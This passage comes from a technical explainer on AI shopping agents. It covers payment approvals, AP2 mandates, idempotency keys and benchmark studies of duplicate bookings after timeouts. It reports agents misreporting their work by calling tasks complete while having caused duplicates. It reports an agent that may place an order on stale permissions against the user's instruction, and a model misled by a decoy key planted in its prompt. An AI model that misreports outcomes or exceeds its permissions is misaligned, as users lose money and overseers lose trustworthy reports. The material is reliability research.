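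Deadlines can also reject approvals that are still good. In the sensor network, the average score was −960 without a freshness check and −1,200 with a fixed deadline (higher is better). The researchers' alternative, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, also scored −960, but it reduced the share of expired approvals from 24.0% to zero. They compared the effect on performance only in this simulator, and another deadline or fallback action might have done better.

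The shield estimates how long an approval will last by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change:

time left ≈ (limit − current value) / average recent change per unit of time

Suppose the hotel's price has recently moved by an average of 5 euros an hour. At 380 euros, the estimate is (400 − 380) / 5 = 4 hours, and at 395 euros it is one hour. An agent could use this to decide how soon to remind a user who hasn't answered.

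The estimate should not replace the final reread. It depends on the future resembling the recent past, but a hotel can raise its price from 380 to 430 euros in one step. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, which uses an average of recent changes rather than the largest possible change. Across the five simulators, up to 1.8% of the approvals their method passed still expired.

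For purchases, it is probably best to set a deadline on the approval and also check the facts at the commit. The deadline covers changes that the seller can't see, such as the user deciding not to travel. It should be no later than the end of any hold or price guarantee, unless the user has agreed to a new price after that.

### Signed mandates in AP2

AP2 turns the user's approval into signed digital records called mandates. A checkout mandate authorizes the purchase and goes to the seller. A payment mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the payment companies. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they work when the user is present. For the hotel, the steps would be:

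1. The hotel creates and signs a checkout with the room and a total of 380 euros.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the purchase to the user.
3. The user approves it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the hotel's checkout, which is a short code that changes if anything in the checkout does.
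4. The payment companies verify the payment mandate. The hotel verifies the checkout mandate and compares its hash with the latest checkout.
5. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts that report success or failure.

If the hotel raises the price to 395 or 420 euros and issues a new checkout, the hash no longer matches and the agent needs a new approval. AP2 thus checks the version when the user is present, which prevents stale approvals but requires the user to approve again even after a harmless price rise.

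In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what the user and each company saw. Under AP2, the signature vouching for the user's consent can rely on either a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, or the agent provider's own signing key. In the second case, the seller has to trust the provider to sign only after the user has approved. Neither signature proves that the user read the screen. AP2 also leaves the rules for settling disputes to others.

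### Approval before the user leaves

When the user won't be present for a purchase, AP2 uses open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished checkout. The documentation gives the example of buying shoes when their price drops below 100 dollars. The agent must first restate the user's request as it understands it, and the user confirms this on the trusted screen. When the agent later finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that checkout with its own key. The seller and payment companies then check that the purchase is within the user's limits.

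With an open mandate for at most 400 euros, the agent could book the room at 395 euros without asking again, but a payment of 420 euros would fail the check. This is a precondition check, so an open mandate can be useful even when the user is away from the phone for only 20 minutes. The developer has to write the limit as 40000 because the standard defines it in cents. One of the documentation's short examples incorrectly gives a maximum of 100.50.

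Version 0.2 defines limits such as the seller, the items, the amount, the payment date and the number of repeat payments, but none on cancellation terms. The mandate could require a hotel's refundable rate if the hotel gave that rate its own item number. Otherwise a developer would have to define a new kind of limit. Sellers must treat a limit they don't recognize as a failure, and can then bring the user back to approve the final checkout.

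Expiry is optional in the mandate's format. The specification recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs for its task, and the open mandates in the documentation's examples last one hour. An hour might be enough to buy tickets when a sale opens, but waiting for a price to drop can take weeks. The longer the mandate lasts, the more likely it is that the user has bought the shoes elsewhere or no longer wants them, even though every condition in the mandate still holds.

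Mandates also don't stop an agent from making a poor choice within its limits. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says only that the limits bound the damage. To prevent duplicates, AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has received a signed receipt showing that the first was rejected. After a timeout, the agent has no such receipt, so under this rule it can't just retry the purchase. But payment companies may accept overlapping mandates, since AP2 allows them to reject these but doesn't require it, so much of the protection depends on the agent's own software. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each mandate before the agent's key signs it.

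Older permissions can bypass these limits. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent may still have access to the user's shop account from an approval given weeks earlier. If the agent places an order, the shop will accept it because the access is valid and the instruction not to buy never left the AI company's system.

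If the shop required a checkout mandate, it would refuse that order because the user never approved a purchase. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for the wider shopping process, AP2 applies only if both the business and the agent's platform support it, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is also developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

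Users also need a way to withdraw an advance approval. Otherwise, someone who books a hotel by phone while the agent is still watching prices could end up with two rooms, even if the agent stays within a valid mandate. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates and notify them even when the agent buys on its own. A notice shortly before a non-refundable purchase, with a button to stop it, would be more useful than a receipt afterward.

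## How can a repeated request be made harmless?

A user who approves one booking can end up with two if the harness sends the request again after a timeout. The repeat does no harm if the request is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting a delivery address is idempotent, because repeating the request leaves the address unchanged. Charging a card 380 euros isn't, because each charge takes another 380 euros.

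If f is the change that a request makes to a record x, the request is idempotent when f(f(x)) = f(x). Rewording a request can sometimes make it idempotent. For example, "set the stay to two nights" can replace "add a night", which would add two nights if it arrived twice. An idempotent request can still do harm if a copy arrives late. If a user sets the delivery address to home and then changes it to the office, a delayed copy of the first request would change it back unless the shop also checks the record's version.

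New bookings and payments are harder because each request normally creates another booking or payment. The Amazon Web Services guidance *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that a client can easily make an action happen at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. Making it happen exactly once is more difficult because the client has to keep repeating the request and the service has to recognize the repeats.

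### What the server does with a key

An idempotency key lets the service recognize them. The client creates the key, usually a long random string, and sends it with every copy of the request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* set out the rules for version 1 of the company's API, the interface through which other software uses its services. If the hotel followed the same rules, its server would handle a booking like this:

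1. When the request first arrives, the server finds no record of the key. It saves the key with the details of the request, books the room and saves its reply.
2. If a copy arrives while the server is still working, the server returns status code 409, "Conflict". The harness should wait and then send the same request with the same key, because a new key could start a second booking.
3. If a copy arrives after the server has finished, the server returns the saved reply and doesn't book again. The harness now has the confirmation that got lost.
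4. If a request arrives with the same key but different details, such as other dates, the server returns an error.
5. If a copy arrives after the server has deleted the key, the server can't recognize it and books another room.

The server has to save the key and the booking as a single all-or-nothing change. Malcolm Featonby of AWS explains why in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (announced in 2021). If the server crashes after saving only the key, it will treat the retry as a repeat of a booking that doesn't exist. If it crashes after saving only the booking, the retry will create a second booking.

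Featonby also explains why the server should answer a repeated request with a confirmation rather than an error such as "already exists". Rejecting the request would prevent a duplicate, but the client couldn't tell whether its own request or someone else's had created the booking.

A saved confirmation can be stale. Stripe's version 1 returns the original reply, with a header that marks it as a repeat. If the hotel canceled the booking an hour later, the saved reply would still show it as confirmed. Amazon's service for renting virtual computers instead returns the current status. In Featonby's example, the original reply lists a new machine as "pending", a repeat a few minutes later lists it as "running", and a repeat after the customer has shut it down lists it as "terminated". With a service like Stripe's, the harness should take the booking number from the saved reply and then fetch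 the booking's current status.

### Failures and changed details

Stripe also saves failures that occur after the operation has begun, so repeating such a request returns the same error. The most awkward case is status code 500, an internal server error, because the payment may have gone through. Stripe tells developers to find out what happened before they try a new key. If Stripe rejects a request before the operation begins, for example because the client has sent too many requests, it saves nothing and the client can use the key again.

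In version 2 of the API, however, repeating a failed request makes Stripe try the work again and return an updated response, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*. A harness that uses both versions therefore has to handle the same error in two ways.

Because the server compares the details, the harness must save the whole request along with the key. If the harness gets a new one-time payment token for the retry, or the model rewrites the guest's name or adds a note about a late arrival, the request no longer matches the original, and a hotel that follows these rules rejects it.

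If the details have to change, for example because the hotel refused the booking when the room now costs 395 euros, the harness can send the new total with a new key. Stripe's condition for doing so is that the original operation didn't succeed and isn't still running. A refusal proves this, but after a timeout the original operation may have succeeded or may still be running.

### Where a key stops working

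Services keep keys for very different lengths of time. Chargebee, the billing service, recognizes repeats for 30 minutes, while Amazon Pay stores its keys indefinitely.

| Service | How long a key protects a retry |
|---|---|
| Chargebee | 30 minutes |
| Stripe, version 1 | 24 hours |
| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days |
| Amazon Pay | Indefinitely |

An agent's task can run longer than the shorter periods. If a request times out on Monday at 6 p.m. and the user reopens the task on Tuesday at 7 p.m., 25 hours have passed, and a retry with the original key may charge the card again. The harness should therefore save the time of the original request and stop retrying before the period ends. Stripe tells developers not to retry after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one, until they know what happened, and to contact support if they can't find out.

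A key also works only within the service that stores it, and sometimes only within part of that service. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* warns that the same request with the same key launches a second machine if the client sends it to another geographic region. Similarly, an agent that tries to book a hotel room through one travel site and then retries through another can end up with two bookings at the same hotel, even if it reuses the key.

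Intermediaries can break the protection too. Suppose a travel site recognizes the agent's key but passes bookings on to the hotel without one. If the site's connection to the hotel times out and its software tries again, the hotel may record two bookings for one request from the agent. To prevent this, the site would have to send the hotel its own key and reuse that key whenever it retries the booking.

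### How an agent can pay twice although every key works

Many software libraries create keys automatically. Stripe's libraries can do this for their own retries, and version 2 of Stripe's API generates a key if the client sends none. These keys protect retries that the library makes within one call. But if an agent retries by calling the tool again, that call is indistinguishable to the library from a request for a second room.

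In the hotel example, suppose the library sends the booking with key A, gets no reply and resends it with the same key. The hotel recognizes the copy and keeps a single booking, but its second reply is also lost. The harness reports a timeout to the model, which calls the booking tool again. The library creates key B for this call. Another guest has just canceled, so the hotel has a free room and makes a second booking. The user pays 760 euros, although the library and the hotel both handled the keys correctly.

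The key identified an attempt, when it should have identified the purchase the user wanted. A model may start a new attempt because it made a new plan after an error, because it resumed after a crash without any memory of the earlier request, or because another agent handed it the task with a summary such as "hotel not booked yet". Stripe addresses part of this problem in its documentation, which tells developers to create and store a key themselves if their application retries across separate calls or restarts.

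Deriving the key from the request's contents gives identical requests the same key, even when both are intended. Featonby reports that this approach doesn't work in every case at Amazon, because a customer may want two identical machines. A hotel guest may likewise want two identical rooms. The opposite error, in which a repeated request gets a different key, is probably more common with agents, because a language model seldom writes the same free text twice. For example, it may enter the guest as "J. Smith" in one call and "John Smith" in the next.

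| Source of the key | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The software library creates one for each call | The model's next call gets a new key |
| The model writes one | The model may invent a new key or copy the wrong one |
| The harness calculates one from the request | Two rooms the user wants look like one, and a reworded request looks new |
| The harness stores one for each intended purchase | Another agent may not have access to the stored key |

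### One key for each intended purchase

Stripe suggests deriving the key from something like the ID of a shopping cart, which stays the same if the customer presses "pay" twice. An agent needs a similar record of each purchase, kept outside the model's context so that it survives a restart. For the hotel, it could work as follows:

1. When the user asks for the room, ordinary code creates a purchase record with the dates, the 400-euro limit and a random key.
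2. Once the agent has chosen a room, the harness adds the exact request to the record and saves it. Only then does it send the request.
3. The booking tool accepts the number of the purchase record, and the harness looks up the key. The model never writes or chooses it.
4. Every later attempt uses the stored key and request, whether the library, the model, a restarted program or another agent makes it.
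5. The harness marks the purchase as complete when the hotel confirms it. The harness creates a new key only if it has proof that the earlier request failed and can't still take effect.

The harness should save the key before sending the request. If it crashes between these steps, it can send the request after restarting, and the hotel will treat the request as new. If it sent the request first and crashed before saving the key, it could no longer repeat the request safely.

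The purchase record also helps prevent a double booking when the agent tries to switch hotels. A key alone can't do this, because the other hotel has never received it and would accept the booking. As long as the record shows an unresolved request at the original hotel, the harness can block a booking anywhere else. The user can override the block, for instance if it's nearly midnight and a second room is worth paying for.

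A key shouldn't stop the user from deliberately buying the same thing again. If the user says "book another room for my parents", the harness should create a second purchase record with its own key, and its own approval if the purchase requires one. For a weekly grocery order, it could create one record per week, so a retry on Tuesday reuses Monday's key and next Monday's order gets a new one.

The hard case is a user who repeats "book the room" ten minutes after a timeout. The user might want a second room but is much more likely to be asking whether the booking worked. The agent could ask, "Your earlier booking is still unconfirmed. Do you want a second room as well?" The model shouldn't be able to create another purchase record on its own, because that would again let it duplicate the booking.

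Using the record's details, such as the guest's name and dates, as the key would be risky. Stripe advises against putting personal information in keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) also warns that attackers might guess simple keys and use them to retrieve replies meant for other customers. A random key that the harness stores avoids both problems.

### When a retry is justified

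RetryBench, the test by Liu and colleagues, has a strict rule for when an agent may retry after a timeout. The agent must have either a valid key or proof that the original attempt has ended without effect and can't commit later. In symbols:

Justified(a) = Protected(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c): Ended(w) ∧ NoEffect(w)

Here, a is the proposed retry, including its key; o is what the agent has observed; and c is what the service guarantees. W(o, c) is the set of all situations consistent with both o and c. The retry is justified if its key protects it, or if, in every such situation, the original request has ended without changing anything. The key protects the retry only if the original request used the same key, the details of the two requests match, and the service still stores the key. Adding a key to the retry doesn't help if the original request had none.

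If no situation fits both the observation and the guarantees, W is empty. A statement about all members of an empty set is automatically true, so the formula would allow any retry. Liu and colleagues exclude this case and require the agent to treat the contradiction as an error.

In the hotel example, an empty list of reservations therefore doesn't justify a retry without a key. A lookup would justify one only if it reads the state of the original request and can distinguish "failed" from "still in progress". An x402 payment authorization that has expired without settling also justifies a retry without a key.

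RetryBench applies each decision to three hidden situations. Waiting produces no new information in this test, so it has the same result as stopping without claiming success.

| Agent's decision | The original attempt failed for good | It is still in progress and will succeed | It succeeded, but the lookup is outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | One booking | One booking | One booking |
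| Retry with another key | One booking | Two bookings | Two bookings |
| Wait or report the outcome as unknown | No booking | One booking | One booking |

The actual tasks were in software development, such as opening an issue or publishing a release, but a hotel booking would follow the same pattern. The test counts a retry with the wrong key as unjustified even if it happens to produce only one booking. It also records whether the agent finished the task, because a test that only counted duplicates would give a perfect score to an agent that never retried anything.

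### A wrong key with a convincing name

Liu and colleagues tested whether models choose the right key when they can see two. In the prompt, they gave the model the original key, told it that the service would recognize this key for 24 hours, and warned it that an empty lookup proved nothing. In some versions they also included a useless second key, and only its description varied among those versions. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with 40 decisions for each version.

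| Description of the decoy | Retried with the right key | Retried with the decoy | Left the outcome unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, chose the right key every time. Luna's problem also appeared with other wordings. Luna chose the right key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt described the decoy as a possible, potential or proposed recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when it described the decoy as another, additional or different key string.

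Luna probably read "recovery key" as a suggestion to use the decoy for recovery. Why an explicit disclaimer made it abandon so many safe retries is less obvious. Luna used the right key 39 times out of 40 when the disclaimer said "not suggested for use", but only 25 times when it said "not an endorsement". A developer who rewords the prompt to fix the problem could easily make it worse.

The researchers ran the models without extended reasoning and planted the decoy, so the figures don't show how often an agent would choose a wrong key in ordinary use. However, a log or an old example in the context could also contain a wrong key. If the harness attaches the key, the model doesn't choose one, so the description makes no difference. In LIMBO, the simulation of six services, none of the 432 retries that repeated the original key led to a duplicate.

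In another experiment, the models had no key and were told only that a lookup had found nothing, not that the result could be outdated. Terra chose to retry in 93% of its 384 decisions, and the older GPT-5.4 in about 76%. Both retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. Liu and colleagues don't count these retries as errors because the prompt left out the facts needed to judge them. But many real tools leave out the same facts, and an agent that retries by default will sometimes make the same purchase twice.

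### What the protocols require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A tool's developer can add the label `idempotentHint` to indicate that an agent can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. MCP's maintainers stress that such labels are only hints (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The labels are optional, many developers leave them out, and an agent should ignore them unless it trusts the server that supplies the tool. If the label is missing, the agent should assume that repeating the call is unsafe.

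A booking tool that takes the idempotency key as an argument could accurately carry this label, since two calls with the same arguments would make only one booking. But the label doesn't prevent a second booking if the model fills in a different key on the second call.

The July 2026 revision of MCP makes a lasting key more important. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client can no longer resume a reply after the connection breaks and has to send the request again with a new ID. The booking tool may already have contacted the hotel by then, and the new ID doesn't link the two attempts. The revision didn't add an idempotency key, but a developer can pass one as an ordinary tool argument, which is how the revision has servers pass any information they need across calls.

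The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which ChatGPT's shopping feature uses, has a header for idempotency keys. The protocol's *Checkout* lists the header as optional in the December 11, 2025 version. The catalog pkg.go.dev includes software for a later version, dated April 17, 2026, so developers should check the rules of the version they use. xpay's *ACP*, a vendor's page on the protocol, also reports an open request for guidance on how long keys should last.

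The protocol's checkout sessions provide some protection even without a key. If the agent tries to complete a session that is already completed or canceled, the shop returns a 409, and the agent can retrieve the session to find out which it is. This works only if the agent stays in the original session. If it opens a new one after a timeout and gets a new payment token for it, the shop can accept a second order.

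The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has worked on a common header that different services can use for these keys. The draft by Jena and Dalal forbids clients from reusing a key for a request with different contents and requires services to publish their rules, including when keys expire. Most of its other provisions are recommendations, including that clients send a key with each request and that servers return the original result for a repeated request and an error for a copy that arrives while the original is still being processed.

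The draft expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard. Stripe and Adyen already use the header name it proposes, but PayPal uses a different header and Square puts the key in the body of the request. A harness therefore can't protect every purchase by adding the same header to every request. Jena and Dalal point out that a client can't assume a server supports the key unless it knows so in advance. A server that ignores the key may accept the request anyway, without warning the agent.

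Before letting an agent retry through any shopping protocol, including UCP, developers should find out whether the seller must recognize keys, for how long, and how it handles a repeated request. If a service doesn't guarantee that it will recognize keys, a safer default is to send the request once. An AWS code example for programs that resume after a crash allows an update to a user's record to be repeated but runs a card charge at most once, with automatic retries switched off.

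## What should an agent do when it cannot tell whether a transaction went through?

Before resending a booking request that has no idempotency key, the agent has to find out whether the first one took effect. It usually does this with a read-back, a query made after the request, such as a lookup of the user's reservations.

### What a lookup can reveal

After a timeout, the request may have failed, it may still be in progress, or the reply may have been lost. The request may also have taken effect only in part, for instance if the hotel's system recorded the reservation but crashed before authorizing the card.

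| What happened | What a list of reservations shows | What a status query for the request shows |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel never carried out the request | No booking | Failed, or no such request |
| The hotel booked the room, but the reply was lost | The booking, once the visibility lag has passed | Confirmed |
| The request is still in progress | No booking | In progress |
| The request took effect in part | An incomplete booking | Depends on the service |

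An up-to-date list of bookings will show one whose confirmation was lost, but if the booking is missing, the agent can't tell whether the request failed or is still being processed. To detect a partial booking, the harness has to compare the details. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana count an invoice as recorded only if its number and amount are right, since a search also returns half-written records. For the hotel, the harness should compare the dates, the number of rooms, the total and the payment.

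Some booking services offer a status query. Emerging Travel Group's *Check booking process* documents one for hotel orders, with separate values for success, error, a booking still in progress, and a card check that the customer has to complete. An agent that receives "processing" should not book again yet. A status query can still miss a request stuck on its way to the service, because the service has no record of it.

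### Why checking cannot guarantee a single booking

If a request may commit late and nobody knows how late, an agent cannot guarantee exactly one booking by looking for the booking and sending the request again only if it isn't there. Li proves that this holds for every rule of this kind.

Suppose the hotel doesn't accept keys, and its reservation list lags by up to one minute. Suppose also that if the first request failed, the agent always books the room within 10 minutes of the timeout. In case A, the first request is gone for good. In case B, it is waiting in a queue and will commit 12 minutes after the timeout.

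1. In case A, the agent can get the room only by sending the booking again, so it does that within 10 minutes.
2. In case B, the hotel records nothing during those 10 minutes, so every lookup returns the same result as in case A.
3. The agent can act only on what it has observed. It therefore sends the booking again in case B too.
4. At 12 minutes the original request commits, and the user has two bookings.

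In general, suppose the agent always completes the booking within time T in case A, the visibility lag is λ, and the original request is delayed by δ. The agent then makes a duplicate in case B whenever δ > T + λ. A more patient agent has a larger T, but if δ has no known limit, it can still exceed T + λ. A smarter model would have the same problem, because the information it would need doesn't exist yet.

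Choosing at random whether to resend a booking request doesn't help. An agent that resends it half the time leaves the user without a room in half of the cases where the first request failed, and with two bookings in half of the cases where it succeeded.

The proof covers only agents that always complete the task, so an agent that sometimes stops and asks a person can avoid the duplicate. It also assumes that lookups show only finished bookings. If a status query also reports unfinished requests, the agent can tell the two cases apart at the second step. If the hotel guarantees that every request finishes or fails within a time Δ, the agent can wait Δ + λ after sending the request and then look. With a limit of five minutes and a lag of one minute, an empty list six minutes after the request was sent proves that the request failed.

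### Why reusing one key can

Li also proves that a key solves the problem if the service carries out at most one request with each key. Every copy of the request has the same key, including the original still in the queue, so the original and the retry can't both create a booking, whichever reaches the hotel first. If the agent keeps repeating the request until it receives an answer, at least one copy must have reached the hotel. In case B, the retry books the room, and when the original arrives at 12 minutes, the hotel recognizes its key and does nothing.

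For this to work, the hotel has to store the key until the last delayed copy of the request has arrived. If a request only partly took effect, the hotel must also resume where it stopped.

### How often agents got it wrong in LIMBO

Li measured how often agents make duplicates, which the proof doesn't establish, by running 25,930 episodes in LIMBO, the simulation of six services. The episodes used nine models from five companies. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as billing customers for an invoice and emailing the finance department, or announcing a software release on two platforms.

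The services had different rules, as real ones do. Billing accepted keys and showed new charges immediately. Sent emails took up to two minutes to appear in the sent folder, and one social network had no list of posts. Of the eleven kinds of request that would create a duplicate if repeated, two accepted a key. Agents could also wait on a simulated clock, ask a human operator for help, and list any operations whose outcome was uncertain in their final report.

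Li attached each fault to a particular request, so every model encountered the same fault at the same point. The percentages below therefore show how often the agent caused a duplicate in episodes with a given fault, not how often such faults occur.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The request took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The request took effect, but the service reported an internal error | 8% | 47% |
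| The request timed out and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The weaker models are Microsoft's MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its episodes.

The frontier models handled lost replies well because they nearly always checked whether a request had gone through before repeating it. When the request had failed, agents still completed the task in 99% of episodes, so they weren't simply avoiding retries.

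But the same habit failed when the request was delayed. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It checked the list of posts, didn't find the post and published again. It checked the list once more, then finished the other work and reported the task complete. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt.

An agent gets no warning when its request is delivered twice. Eight of the nine models had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%, which suggests that the outcome depended on the request and hardly at all on the model. Even a careful agent can prevent this kind of duplicate only by attaching an idempotency key before it sends the request, if the service accepts one.

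Li also estimated how much of the explainable variation in duplicates came from each factor. For faults that an immediate lookup could settle, the choice of model accounted for 53% and the service's rules for 30%. For late commits and double deliveries, the model accounted for 8% and the rules for 81%. A better model can therefore prevent many duplicates for a company whose main problem is lost replies, but not for one whose requests tend to get stuck in queues.

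### Why a misleading lookup was worse than none

Frontier models duplicated 28% of requests when they could check an up-to-date list, 31% when they could check only a delayed one, and 13% when they had no way to check. These figures combine lost replies, misleading errors, late commits and partly completed batches, and they cover only requests that did not accept a key.

The agents' behavior explains the difference. Without a lookup, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes. When they had a lookup, they usually checked it, found nothing and concluded that the request had failed. But the lookup didn't show whether the request could still take effect, which was what they needed to know.

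This finding needs some caution because the 13% comes from a single kind of request. The social network was the only service in LIMBO without a lookup. The simulated operator also always told the truth and took 15 minutes to answer. By then a request that was 90 seconds late had already taken effect, so part of the benefit of asking probably came from waiting. A hotel receptionist who checks the same list after one minute would do no better than the agent.

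When a reply was lost and the agent checked the list before repeating the request, it still caused a duplicate in 13.4% of cases if the list was delayed, compared with 0.8% if the list was up to date.

### Waiting before the second attempt

Agents that decided for themselves how long to wait did badly. In late-commit episodes, 123 agents waited at least a minute before repeating the request, and all 123 caused a duplicate. Nearly all were using a delayed list and waited as long as its documented lag, but they counted from the error message instead of from the moment the request took effect, which they couldn't know.

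If an email leaves 90 seconds late and the folder lags by two minutes, the email may not show up until 210 seconds after the first attempt. If an agent receives a timeout after 30 seconds and then waits two minutes, it checks the folder 150 seconds after that attempt and finds nothing.

Li then had the harness hold back an agent's repeat of any request whose outcome was unknown until a set time after the original, plus the documented lag. The harness then looked for the result and let the repeat through only if it found nothing. Li tested four models in two sets of episodes. In one set, every late request took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with many short delays and a long tail. An episode counted as a success if the agent finished the task with no duplicates.

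| Method | Success, fixed delay | Success, long-tailed delay | Average episode time, long-tailed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Harness waits 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Harness waits 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Harness waits 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Harness waits 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every request accepts a key | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

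Waiting before retrying works very well if the maximum delay is short and known. In that case, waiting two minutes did better than using idempotency keys, because agents sometimes used the keys wrongly. When the delays had a long tail, however, 18% of them lasted longer than an hour, and every retry made after an hour's wait in those cases caused a duplicate.

An imaginary client that could see unfinished requests, and so waited only as long as necessary, reached 99% with the long-tailed delays, and its episodes averaged 19.5 minutes. That is roughly the best any waiting rule could do, and someone booking a hotel might accept it. But a real agent can't see the hotel's queue, and the price may change while it waits.

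### What happened when every request accepted a key

In another experiment, Li changed the services so that every request that could create a duplicate accepted a key. The only new instruction the agents received was the description of the new field. They attached a key in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The share fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

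Agents caused the remaining late-commit duplicates by omitting or changing the keys. They repeated 56 requests whose first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two other cases the agent changed the key for the second attempt, for example by adding "retry1" to the end, and both led to a duplicate. A harness that attaches one key per purchase prevents both mistakes. When Li's software attached keys automatically, agents passed 99% of episodes across all the faults in this experiment.

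Li repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol in four harnesses. In every harness, the model's duplicate rate was 35% to 37% under the original rules and zero once every request accepted a key. A shopping company could therefore prevent more duplicates by adding one field to its booking interface than customers could by switching agents.

### When the harness makes things worse

In LIMBO, hidden automatic retries cut the pass rate from 72% to 50%. When a reply was lost, the retry duplicated the transaction before the model could check whether the first attempt had gone through. The careful models lost their advantage, with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each passing 51% of episodes and MAI-Code passing 48%.

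The harm came from resending requests with an unknown outcome. In another condition, the harness resent a request only if the service had clearly but temporarily refused it, because the service was overloaded or the client had sent too many requests. Pass rates barely changed. A booking harness can safely automate retries after such refusals.

A second problem arose with a "guard" that Li built, a program of fewer than 200 lines that sits between the agent and the services. It attaches keys where it can, looks for the result before allowing a repeat, checks again after the documented lag, and blocks repeats it can't verify. It also tells the model when an outcome is unknown and that it will check before any identical retry.

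For MAI-Code, the guard raised the pass rate from 59% to 76%. For GPT-6 Sol, it lowered the rate from 79% to 76%, and the loss came from late commits:

| GPT-6 Sol after a late commit | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the operator | 12% | 3% |
| Checked, then repeated the request | 59% | 88% |
| Caused a duplicate | 50% | 71% |

GPT-6 Sol seems to have relied on the promised check and stopped asking for help. But the guard's lookup was no better than the model's own at detecting a request still in the queue. Li recommends that such software attach keys silently or tell the model that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it. For the hotel, a suitable message would be "The first booking request may still take effect. The list of reservations can't rule this out."

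### Instructions helped the weaker models most

Every task in LIMBO ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. Few users would add that to a hotel request. Li removed the instruction and reran the same episodes with six of the models.

| Type of fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup could settle the outcome | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
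| Double delivery | 74% | 75% |

For the faults that a lookup could settle, the rate rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. The headline figure of 0.5% for lost replies therefore makes agents look a little better than they are in ordinary use. Developers can put the sentence in the harness's standing instructions so users don't have to remember it.

Adding five more sentences of advice about timeouts, delayed lists and keys raised MAI-Code's pass rate from 59% to 67% but changed the results of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 by at most one point. Accurate documentation seems more valuable than longer advice. When Li removed the notes on how out of date each list could be, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%.

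Advice can also make an agent give up too soon. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) had agents create an issue and a report in a real installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. Some agents received a neutral reminder to continue, while others received a list of unfinished steps and an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. The success rate of GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, was 65.7% with the reminder and 57.4% with the advice.

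In 20 matched pairs of runs, the agent with the neutral reminder succeeded and the agent with the advice failed. In all 20, the service had only returned a request to slow down for one or five seconds, but the advised agents made no further tool calls. Gupta can't determine which part of the advice caused this, but a general instruction to stop when in doubt is risky. It is better for code to recognize the ambiguous cases and let the agent continue after a clear "try again later".

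Agents in LIMBO also showed no sign of taking more care when an action was irreversible. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that they were less careful with irreversible actions. The harness shouldn't count on the model to take extra care when booking a non-refundable hotel room.

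In episodes with a duplicate, agents reported the task as completed 90% of the time and left the list of uncertain operations empty 80% of the time. In the LinkedIn episode, the agent had received a timeout and could have mentioned it. The harness has its own record of the timeout and can add it to the report regardless of what the model writes.

### How LIMBO compares with two related studies

Mansoor and colleagues found a much larger benefit from checking before a retry than Li did. They tested one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks: activating a customer account (including sending one welcome message) and recording an invoice. They compared an agent that retried without checking with one whose software looked for the result first. Each of the 300 runs included random faults at a low, medium or high rate.

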